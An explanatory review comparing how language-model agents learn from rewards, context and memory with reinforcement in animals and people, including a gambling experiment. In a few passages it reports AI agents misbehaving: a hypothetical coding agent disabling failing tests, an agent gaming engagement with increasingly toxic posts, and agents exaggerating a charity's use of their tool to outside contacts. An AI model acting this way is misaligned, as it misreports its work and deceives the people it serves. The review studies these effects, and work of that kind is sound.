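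Even a rule from the psychological tradition can fail to produce extinction. In the formula that Wechsler and colleagues build on, the probability of an action is its total past payoff divided by the total for all actions. When payoffs stop, the totals no longer change, so the probabilities stay the same. Old payoffs lose influence only if the modeller adds forgetting.

A writer who claims that an agent learns by the same process as an animal should therefore specify the process. "The agent learned by reinforcement, as animals do" could refer to prediction errors, direct adjustment of actions, working memory or habit. The strongest shared feature is contingency, which experimenters can vary directly in both agents and animals. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) does this with yoked copies of a model.

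Some researchers look for resemblances beyond reinforcement. The psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats that had wandered through a maze without food quickly performed well once food appeared, so they had learned something before any reward. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that models trained first on unrewarded exploration and then with rewards did slightly better than models trained with rewards throughout. On some benchmarks, however, one model did worse after either kind of training than it had before. Even a consistent advantage would only be a similarity in performance, and wouldn't show that a model's weights store anything like what Tolman's rats learned about the maze.

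### Rewards that the model reads

Within a session, a deployed agent can usually adjust to rewards only through its context. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They gave a model a task, scored its answer, and put the answer and its score, labelled "Reward", into the next prompt. This record grew with each attempt. They also gave the model written instructions, alternately to try something different and to build on the highest-scoring answers.

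One task was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With scores in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems in at least one of 50 attempts. Independent attempts, with the best one picked using the true answer, reached 49%. Methods in which the model criticised its earlier attempts in words reached 44% and 47%. GPT-4.1 had produced the scores itself by estimating how promising each step was on a scale from 0 to 3, so they didn't come from a reliable source.

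Song and colleagues tested whether the scores mattered by replacing them all with zeros, and performance fell. The model also did much worse when it was given no scores and only asked for different answers. In another test, it had to reconstruct the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training ended. Its attempts kept getting closer to the real abstracts over 200 rounds, while independent samples stopped improving early. This makes it unlikely that the model was merely retrieving an answer it already had.

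Song and colleagues call their results a "duck test" for reinforcement learning: if the process behaves like reinforcement learning, it probably is. The results are good evidence that the model behaves this way, because its behaviour improved with rewards and suffered without them. They are weaker evidence that the underlying process is reinforcement learning. The best-performing versions all included an instruction that told or allowed the model to build on high-scoring answers, so the model could have improved by following directions about what the numbers meant. Song and colleagues also examined 2,048 attention heads in an open model. These components control which earlier text affects the current output. In 29% of them, attention to an earlier answer correlated with its reward. That fits a process that uses rewards, but a correlation doesn't show that these heads caused the better answers.

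*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar effect with simpler feedback. The models sorted sentences into categories, such as 77 types of question that bank customers ask, and were told only whether each guess was right. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved its accuracy on the bank questions from 6.2% to 72.2%. The models could learn even when the researchers replaced meaningful category names with arbitrary labels. When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, accuracy barely improved.

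But the models learned poorly from mistakes. Under the basic method, which kept every past guess in the context, right or wrong, they barely improved. They learned well when a program removed the wrong guesses, but then the program did much of the selecting, and the model read a growing list of correct examples. An experimenter cannot delete an animal's failures from its history. Monea and colleagues got partial learning without filtering out the mistakes by including only a random sample of past guesses each time.

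Feedback in words raises another difficulty. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) includes tasks that it labels "classical conditioning", in which a cue phrase appears together with a user's complaints about long answers. The tasks check whether the model later answers briefly when the cue returns. This resembles Pavlov's procedure, in which a dog heard a metronome before food and came to salivate at the sound alone. But the complaints also make it clear that the user wants shorter answers, so a model that answers briefly may have made an ordinary inference from the conversation. The label is therefore safe only as a description of the procedure.

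### Similar averages, different choices

More detailed comparisons with people use tasks in which the chooser picks repeatedly between options and has to discover their payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave such tasks to 110 people and to agents running GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each participant made 100 choices between the same two options and saw both options' payoffs after every choice.

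In one task, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 per choice. People chose B 71% of the time, and the agents between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and how it received its history. In another task, the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10, which made it the better choice. Most people and agents avoided it. Psychologists call this pattern underweighting of rare events, and judging by average choice rates alone, the agents seem to share this human bias.

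The agents and people differed greatly in how they responded to recent outcomes. After a rare loss, the agents avoided the risky option on the next round, but the effect had almost gone by the round after that. In 78% to 91% of cases, their choices matched a strategy of picking whatever paid best last time, compared with 67% for people. People acted as if they gave the rare event the least weight three rounds after it, and then more weight again as more rounds passed. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people searching for patterns in the sequence.

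Surprise also made people switch, even towards an option that had just done badly. Among those who had chosen the safe option, 58% moved to the risky one after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1. None of the agents showed this effect. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that language models may be incapable of surprise because they have no expectations about outcomes. Their experiment did not test this, and the absence of one behavioural effect is weak evidence for such a general claim. Their results do show that people and agents can behave alike on average while responding differently to the same history, so an agent's underweighting of rare events supports a pattern claim only at the level of averages.

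A later paper, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), reports a different pattern. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose repeatedly between two planets that might hold gold. The models saw their past choices and results, but not what the other planet would have yielded. When each planet yielded gold 25% of the time, people in earlier research had split their choices about evenly. With the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After a choice that yielded nothing, they switched only 3% to 9% of the time, which is nearly the opposite of following the latest result.

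The two studies used different models and displays, so both results may hold under their own conditions. Some of the rigidity in the planet task was also harmless. When two options are equally rewarding, staying with one doesn't reduce the expected total. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models earned up to 74 rewards in 100 rounds, while a player who knew the odds would earn about 75 on average.

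Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to these choices. With equal payoffs, they estimated learning rates of 0.09 to 0.22 and almost no randomness in choice. On this account, an early success gives one planet a slight advantage, the model nearly always picks the planet with the higher value, and later failures change the values slowly. However, the estimated consistency of choice was close to the maximum the formula allowed, and the formula had no separate term for a tendency to repeat earlier actions. A list of past X's might make another X more likely regardless of reward, which would be positive feedback rather than reinforcement. In that case, the repetition would wrongly appear in the fit as an effect of learned value. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a term for repetition.

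*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from four decks of cards and have to discover that the decks with the largest immediate rewards lose money over time. All the models outscored people and had higher fitted "learning rates". These rates appear to contradict the low ones in the other paper because the two papers use the term in almost opposite senses. In Li and colleagues' formula, a higher rate gives accumulated past outcomes more influence, whereas under Rescorla-Wagner it makes the past fade faster.

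A learning formula can also fit behaviour better than the alternatives and still describe it badly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), players repeatedly decided whether to work. Of the formulas compared, a reinforcement-learning formula best fitted the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. But when the researchers used it to generate new choices, the simulated player worked more and more often, while the actual models almost never worked. Researchers should check that a formula can reproduce a model's behaviour before they interpret its fitted learning rate as a property of the model.

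### What lasts, and what the reward is worth

A model loses what it learned in context when a user starts a fresh conversation and the harness restores no memory file. It then responds as it did before the earlier rewards. In extinction, by contrast, a learned response fades because the action goes unrewarded, and it can return after a rest. A harness can also paste the record of one session into the context of another copy, which will then respond to rewards it never received. Changes from reward training, however, persist across conversations and affect every copy that runs on the new weights.

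Reinforcement in animals also depends on bodily needs. Food reinforces pecking in a hungry pigeon, but much less in one that has just eaten. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) built an arena where eight mice, kept short of water, had to reach a drink while avoiding a robot that blasted them with air. They also trained a program (not a language model) in a simulation that gave +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a blast. The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the program about 80%. The mice explored 77% of the arena, often waited near the entrance, and avoided the robot after a single blast. The program explored 21%, took direct routes and needed several blasts before it changed course. When Han and colleagues let a language model control the simulated mouse, the model took risks much as the trained program did.

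Evolution probably explains much of the mice's caution, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, but the rewards also differ in kind. A mouse that has drunk enough stops working for water, whereas +1 counts the same on the thousandth trial as on the first. A programmer could make the number shrink with each success, but this would only imitate satiation. Nothing in a language model clearly corresponds to hunger, which makes it harder to adapt tests in which researchers feed an animal until it no longer wants the reward, then check whether it keeps responding out of habit. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* nonetheless places reward training under "motivation" and uses a theory of human motivation to divide it into internalised and extrinsic kinds. This is a harmless way to sort training methods, but it is not evidence of a need or a drive.

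### Learning from outcomes or following a rule

Changing the rewards partway through a task tests learning better than a high score does, because a chooser that merely repeats itself will do badly after the change. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared people with macaques in a task where one option always gave a reward and the other never did, until the two swapped. After an unrewarded choice, people switched 96% of the time and macaques 71%.

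The macaques in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* adjusted over several trials, while people usually recovered after one error. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, on a similar task. Centaur's shift away from the option that was no longer rewarded was weak and variable, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

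A reversal does not test extinction, because the other option starts to yield rewards and so both Rescorla-Wagner and REINFORCE predict a change. An extinction test would let a model learn which action is rewarded and then stop all rewards. Song and colleagues' zero-reward condition doesn't do this either, because their model never received a real score in it. There seem to be no direct tests of extinction in current models, nor any tests of Skinner's reward schedules or of matching, the tendency of animals to divide their responses in proportion to the rewards each option yields. The planet task cannot test matching, because choosing only the better planet is compatible with matching.

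The closest recent experiment tested how models respond when outcomes conflict with a stated rule. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models current in January 2026 play rock-paper-scissors. On each of 80 rounds, the model chose to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, it had a 70% chance of winning against one opponent, and then the odds reversed without notice. Some prompts included a sentence such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which became false when the odds reversed.

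With that sentence in the prompt, all four models adapted less well to the reversal. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted more. Letting the models reason at length had limited effects. Behaviour analysts have studied a similar insensitivity in people following instructions for decades. A pigeon cannot be told the rule, so it can learn it only from what happens when it pecks.

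Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt suggest that insensitivity to contingencies is a general property of systems, not one specific to humans. Four language models, all trained on human writing, are too narrow a sample to support that claim. But the result does give researchers a reason to read the whole prompt when an agent persists after its actions stop producing rewards. They should do so before attributing the persistence to past reinforcement, because the prompt may contain an instruction to continue.

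## When does an agent's own output strengthen what it does next?

An agent may also repeat an action because the action already appears in the text it reads. This is positive feedback, in which an output makes more of the same output likely, whether or not it is rewarded. It is easy to mistake for reinforcement, which depends on an action's consequences.

### How output becomes input

An agent's output affects its next step most directly through the context. If the agent has run a command three times, the input for its next step contains three copies of that command.

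A memory file extends the loop to later sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. The agent adds notes to a daily log and keeps lasting facts, preferences and decisions in a second file, which the harness loads into the context of later private sessions. When the context is nearly full, the harness prompts the agent to write down anything worth keeping before the older text is compressed. Each rewrite can change a note's meaning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user's liking for mildly spicy food becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

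Changes to the environment can have a similar effect, even if the harness deletes every note. Suppose a coding agent disables a failing test to finish a task. In a later session, it opens the test file, finds the disabled test and disables another, because that appears to be normal practice in the project.

### An urn without rewards

A simple model shows how much positive feedback can do by itself. An urn starts with two tokens, one marked "retry" and one marked "ask", for two things an agent might do after a failed command. At each step, someone draws a token at random, puts it back, and adds another with the same mark.

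If the first draw is "retry", the urn then holds two retry tokens and one ask token, so the probability of a retry rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second retry raises it to 3/4. Three retries in a row have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads in a row from a fair coin.

The rule doesn't favour either action. If r of the n tokens are marked "retry", the expected share of retry tokens after the next draw is

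(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

which is the same as before the draw. But the share does settle down. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points, whereas once the urn holds 100 tokens, a single draw moves it by less than one. The final value differs from urn to urn, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Early chance largely decides it: after three retries in a row, there is a 94% probability that retries will make up more than half of all draws in the long run.

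Ten agents that worked like this would each vary at first and then develop a steady preference. To an observer, these preferences would look like habits produced by ten different histories of reward, although no outcome had affected any of them.

If we instead add a token only when the action succeeds, retrying becomes more frequent because of its consequence, so this is reinforcement. But if both actions succeed half the time, the behaviour looks much the same as before. Failures leave the urn unchanged, and successful draws follow the original rule, so the share of ask tokens again settles at a random value, only more slowly. If asking succeeds more often than retrying, that share gradually approaches 1.

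Reversing the outcomes would tell the two urns apart more reliably than stopping all successes. With no successes, the urn that adds tokens only after a success would keep its current share of retry tokens, and the urn that adds one after every draw would keep the same share on average. Suppose instead that each urn holds eight retry tokens and two ask tokens, and that asking now always succeeds and retrying always fails. In the urn that adds a token after every draw, the expected share of retry tokens stays at 80%. In the other, every new token is an ask token, and the retry share takes about 26 draws on average to fall to 40%.

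The urn responds to repetition in exact proportion, but a language model might not. If doubling the copies of an action more than doubles its weight in the next choice, one action eventually takes over completely, whereas if the weight less than doubles, the two actions drift back towards equal shares. Only experiments can show how a given model responds.

### Models that read their own mistakes

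Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's record affects its later turns by writing mistakes into that record. The model kept a running total. It had a dictionary that assigned each word a number between −99 and 99, and on each turn it looked up a word and added its number to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, so one early mistake didn't make all later turns wrong.

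If a model had a constant 99% chance of getting each step right, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

Context length might have caused some of this decline, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, controlled the proportion that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a history without mistakes, but mistakes lowered their accuracy too.

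Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that answered directly, keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped. Sinha and colleagues also told reasoning models to check their earlier totals, with mixed results. The difficulty of each step may also matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept count reliably when they only had to add 1 on each turn.

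In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found related problems in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers in the context reduced performance by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on coding problems. Increasing the number of repeated mistakes from one to five reduced it by at least another 14%. The model had already failed each coding problem once, so the loss may differ on ordinary problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before answering, but the combined figures don't show whether this protected it.

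A wrong answer harmed performance whether it came from the user or appeared as the model's own earlier reply, so the effect doesn't require a model to recognise an answer as its own. Even a correct solution in the context made models explore fewer alternatives. Agents are especially exposed because they fill their context with their own actions. The effect also depends on training, since Nam and colleagues reduced it by rewarding small models for right answers after artificial mistakes.

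In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, no reward or penalty followed the earlier answers, so reinforcement can't explain the decline. The result supports describing the pattern as positive feedback, in which errors in the record lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a model trained to continue text is likely to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. In a person, the same decline might suggest tiredness or discouragement.

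They also read annotated failures from more realistic agent tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on a general assistance benchmark resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on household tasks in a text game. These are rough estimates, because nobody altered the records to see whether the agents would then have succeeded.

### What memory carries forward

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, simulated shopping and elementary science. Agents running on three models completed ten rounds of 50 practice tasks with the models' weights fixed. The table shows their average success on new tasks afterwards.

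| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules it had drawn from its records | 49% |
| Both records and rules | 49% |
| Records of its actions and their outcomes | 54% |
| Records, with any rules discarded after each task | 60% |

Memory thus helped on average, even when it consisted only of rules. But agents did worse when they kept their rules than when they wrote new ones as needed. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded its rules and 27% when it kept them. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded 96% and 93% of the time, respectively.

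Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose that a faulty rule leads to faulty actions, which stay in the agent's record, and that the agent later draws the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule would not break this loop. The evidence for the full loop is weak. In most of the settings they examined, rules drawn from tasks where the agent had used other rules linked to failure were more likely to be linked to failure themselves, but the difficulty of those tasks could explain this pattern. In a direct test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered success from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task, while correct rules raised it to 40%.

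*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) provides clearer evidence that an agent's stored output affects its later performance. A driving agent saved its own planned routes and consulted them in new situations. It did better when the experimenters replaced the saved routes with correct ones, regardless of how it chose what to save.

Memory added by a harness can also change an agent's behaviour without feedback. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with stored user preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, on tasks where those preferences did not apply. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83% with these preferences in memory, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. This was not feedback, because the agents' own actions had not produced the memories.

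Some memory systems record consequences as well as actions, by noting whether each action succeeded. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents with such records exploited simple rules of thumb that had accompanied past success. Models without the memory made no unsafe choices in the same tests. In one version, the experimenters wrote the past experiences themselves. The effect resembled reinforcement, but the agents' own actions had not produced the recorded successes.

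In 2024, Pan and colleagues described a related problem they called in-context reward hacking. An agent repeatedly revised its social media posts to increase engagement, and the posts also became more toxic. Engagement was a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the agent's owner wanted, and the agent pursued it without any change to its weights.

The AI Village offers less controlled evidence from agents in real use. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer and full internet access, and the organisers set a new open-ended goal every few weeks. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it summarises when the file gets too long. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a project in which agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits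 and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as "social proof" and marked as essential for future messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

Kozobarich reports no reply that rewarded the growing exaggeration, so positive feedback through memory is a plausible explanation. But several agents took part, and nobody repeated the campaign without memory files, so the agents might have exaggerated anyway.

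### Agents without a task

Researchers can also study these loops in agents with no assigned task, because no goal or reward directs what they do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents that they could do what they wanted. Each agent worked in cycles, and its final note from one cycle became input for the next. Six models ran three times each, for ten cycles per run.

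All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. All three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned into philosophical reflection on the agent's own nature. Only Grok 4 did something different each time.

If chance events early on had determined the result, as they do in the urn, runs of the same model should have differed more. The consistency suggests that most models began with a strong leaning, like an urn that starts with 50 tokens of one kind and one of the other. We can't tell how much the feedback contributed, because no agents started each cycle fresh for comparison. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which may have encouraged some of the behaviour.

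One agent wrote of a "sense of accomplishment". Szeider attributes such text to training data and does not claim that the agents were conscious. When the six models rated signs of experience in the agents' histories on a scale from 1 to 10, their ratings of a single agent ranged from 1 to 9, so the ratings give little support to the claim that the agents had experiences.

Conversations between copies of one model also tend to end in ways characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns and converted each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. Different models' conversations began close together and gradually separated. For every model, the squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model was at least 1.5 times the spread of its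 own final replies. The pattern remained when the copies had neutral roles, and selected conversations ended in similar regions when repeated. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors.

The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" attractor that Anthropic described in 2025. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached similar final phases in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge used to classify the phases.

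One proposed explanation is that each copy's reply is slightly more enthusiastic than the message it answers. This would be positive feedback, which researchers could test by replacing one copy's enthusiastic replies with neutral ones. The word "bliss" describes an experience, but these studies measured only text.

### Finding what maintains an action

Applied behaviour analysts face a similar problem when a child repeatedly runs away or hits themselves. The behaviour may bring attention or escape from schoolwork, and it can look the same in either case. To find out which, analysts can use functional analysis, which Iwata and colleagues described in 1982. They arrange the possible consequences one at a time and measure how often the behaviour occurs under each.

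In *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment*, for example, therapists studied children who ran away. In the attention condition, the therapist ignored the child until they ran off, then reprimanded them for 30 seconds. In a demand condition, the therapist sets work and gives the child a break from it when the behaviour occurs. Analysts compare these results with those from a control condition, where toys and attention are freely available.

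*Effectiveness of a Brief Functional Analysis and Functional Communication Training* shows how the results can differ between children. Sasmita averaged six instances of challenging behaviour per session when given work and none in the attention or play conditions, so escape from work seemed to maintain the behaviour. Daniel averaged ten instances when given work and five in the attention condition, so escape and attention both seemed to maintain the behaviour.

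A reversal design checks such a conclusion by removing the consequence and then restoring it. A single before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because something else may have changed at the same time. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a stop-smoking programme that begins just as cigarette prices rise. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* notes that professional guidelines require the effect to appear at least three times.

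We could test an agent in the same way. Suppose it has to download many files from an unreliable server. When a download fails, it can retry or ask the user for another link. Retrying might persist because it gets the file, because it leads the user to send a message, or because the harness eventually removes the difficult file from the list. An experimenter could arrange each consequence separately and compare it with a control condition in which files arrive whatever the agent does.

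To separate consequences from repetition, the experimenter could prepare versions of a record of 20 failed downloads, with ten retries and ten requests for help. The versions would differ only in the lines reporting success or failure. The experimenter would then give each version to many fresh copies of the agent and count how many retry next. The last two columns show the two urns' predictions, starting from one token of each kind.

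| Successful retries | Successful requests | Retries predicted by copying alone | Retries predicted by copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 50% | 25% |

A real model needn't match these percentages. But if the copies retry more often after reading the first version than after reading the last, the recorded consequences must have caused the difference, because the number of earlier retries is the same. That would support a pattern claim, but it would not show that the agent learns as an animal does, because the model may infer from the record which action works.

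A reversal test would then check whether consequences maintain the behaviour as the agent works. In the first phase, the agent would get the file only by retrying. In the second, files would arrive equally often whatever the agent did, so retrying would have no advantage but the total number of successes would stay similar. The experimenter would then restore the original arrangement and repeat the changes.

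The agent's memory complicates this design. In a preliminary run reported in *Layered Mutability* (2026), experimenters altered an agent's description of itself and later restored the original, but most of the change in its output remained. Notes in its memory from the altered phase may have caused this. Clearing the memory would not make the test more informative, because the model would then receive the same input as at the start, and its old behaviour would return automatically.

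Experimenters can avoid this problem by copying the agent, with its full record, each time the consequences change. One copy continues under the old consequences and the other under the new ones. If retries decline only in the copy where they no longer bring the file, getting the file was helping to maintain them. If both copies keep retrying equally often, the experimenter can remove some earlier retries from the record and check whether the agent then retries less. If it does, an engineer could reduce retries by shortening the record, without changing what retrying achieves.

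## Is a model that chases losses showing gambling addiction?

An agent that keeps retrying a download usually wastes only time. When each attempt costs money, the same persistence looks more like a gambling problem, and Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) borrowed clinical vocabulary to describe it in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* They use "addiction-like" for a pattern of choices and state that the term does not mean that a model experiences craving or withdrawal. They make no claim about suffering or moral status.

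Lee and colleagues make a demanding pattern claim. They argue that the models' round-by-round decisions follow rules that match the clinical criteria for pathological gambling: losing control of bet size, chasing losses, and raising one's own goals during play.

### A slot machine that loses money

In the main experiment, a model starts each game with $100 and decides on every round whether to bet or stop. A bet wins 30% of the time, and a win pays three times the stake. A $1 bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average, a loss of 10%, so stopping before the first bet keeps the most money on average.

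Lee and colleagues tested six models, listed in the first results table below. Every stake was $10 under fixed betting, while under variable betting the model chose a stake from $5 to $100. The prompt came in 32 versions, one for each combination of five optional additions: instructions to set a target balance, instructions to maximise reward, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. The two kinds of betting and 32 prompts made 64 conditions. Each model played 50 games in each condition, for a total of 19,200 games across the six models.

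The three betting measures all use r, the stake divided by the balance before the bet:

betting aggression = average of r over all rounds (counting r as 1 if it is higher)

loss chasing = average of max(0, (r_next − r)/r) over all losses with another bet after them

extreme betting = proportion of rounds in which r is at least 0.5

Suppose a model plays these four rounds and then stops:

| Round | Balance | Stake | r | Result |
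|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.10 | Loss |
| 2 | $90 | $18 | 0.20 | Loss |
| 3 | $72 | $18 | 0.25 | Win |
| 4 | $108 | $54 | 0.50 | Loss |

After the first loss, r doubles, a relative rise of 1. After the second, it goes from 0.20 to 0.25, a relative rise of 0.25. Loss chasing is therefore (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The big bet in round 4 doesn't count towards loss chasing because it follows a win. Betting aggression is about 0.26 and extreme betting is 0.25.

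The model staked $18 in both round 2 and round 3, so r rose after the second loss only because the balance had fallen. Repeating a stake after a loss always raises r, by a proportion of stake/(balance − stake). If the balance was $100 before the loss, r rises by 11% for a $10 stake and 67% for a $40 stake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and interpret the measure as exposure to risk after a loss rather than as pure escalation.

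### The freedom to choose a stake

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stakes.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed | Bankrupt, variable | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
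| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Part of the difference comes from the size of the bets. A model that bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and with fixed stakes every model played fewer than ten on average. With stakes of up to $100, one loss can end the game. About two-fifths of Gemini-2.5-Flash's bankruptcies under variable betting came from a single large first bet, which can't be loss chasing because there was no earlier loss to recover.

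After one loss, r rose by an average of 58% under variable betting and 10% under fixed betting. But average stakes under variable betting ranged from $11 to $45 across the models, so some of that 58% probably comes from repeating a larger stake on a reduced balance. After one win, r rose by 28%. A rise after a win requires a larger stake in dollars, because the balance has grown, so the evidence that models raised their stakes is clearer after wins than after losses. Both averages count falls in r as zero, so stakes that varied at random would also produce some rise.

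Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum stake to separate the effect of being free to choose a bet from the effect of its size. One group had to stake the maximum every time, and the other could stake any amount up to it. Across three models, the group that could choose went bankrupt more often at all four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average, even though it staked less per round. These prompts contained all five additions. Without the additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either group.

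A further test on LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $68 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $37 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $31 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31 |

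Bankruptcy rose from 5% to 85% when the model could revise its stake after each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting leads to ruin because it lets the model choose a new stake after a loss, which is the decision where loss chasing happens. But the model can also lower its stake and keep playing. If it has to stake $70 and loses, leaving $30, it must bet all of that or stop, whereas with a variable stake it could bet $5 and continue. The average stake was lowest in the condition with the most bankruptcies, where the model also played about eight times as many rounds as when it chose its stake only once.

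Playing for longer may explain most of the bankruptcies without any chasing. A player who keeps the stake fixed at a third of the starting balance and never stops has about a 69% chance of going bankrupt within 16 rounds, and is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

Lee and colleagues address this objection by comparing games at equal total stakes. With a $70 maximum and all five additions, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 62% of games when it could choose its stakes and 20% when it couldn't. Within the first $200 of stakes, it went bankrupt in 34% and 18% of games, respectively. The gap shrank from 42 points to 16, but its direction was the same in every such comparison. A more direct test would let some copies of a model only lower their stakes after a loss and others only raise them.

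### Targets, hints and instructions

In the second main experiment, models could choose a safe exit or one of three gambles that lose money on average. When the prompt told models to set their own target, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%, while an instruction to maximise reward made almost no difference. The increase was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.3 for Gemma-2-9B, a difference chance could easily produce.

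Models told to set a target also raised it during play in 25% to 37% of games, by a strict count. In the four commercial models, the difference from other prompts remained even when Lee and colleagues counted only cases where a model raised its target after its balance had reached it. Of the study's results, this is the closest to a failure of self-control.

However, a target also gives a model a reason to continue. In one game, Claude-3.5-Haiku had $66 left and wrote that it wanted at least $100. Instructions can have very large effects on such choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that, in a game about racing to develop AI, changing a model's assigned persona from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The paper treats the persona as a strong instruction rather than evidence of a stable preference for risk.

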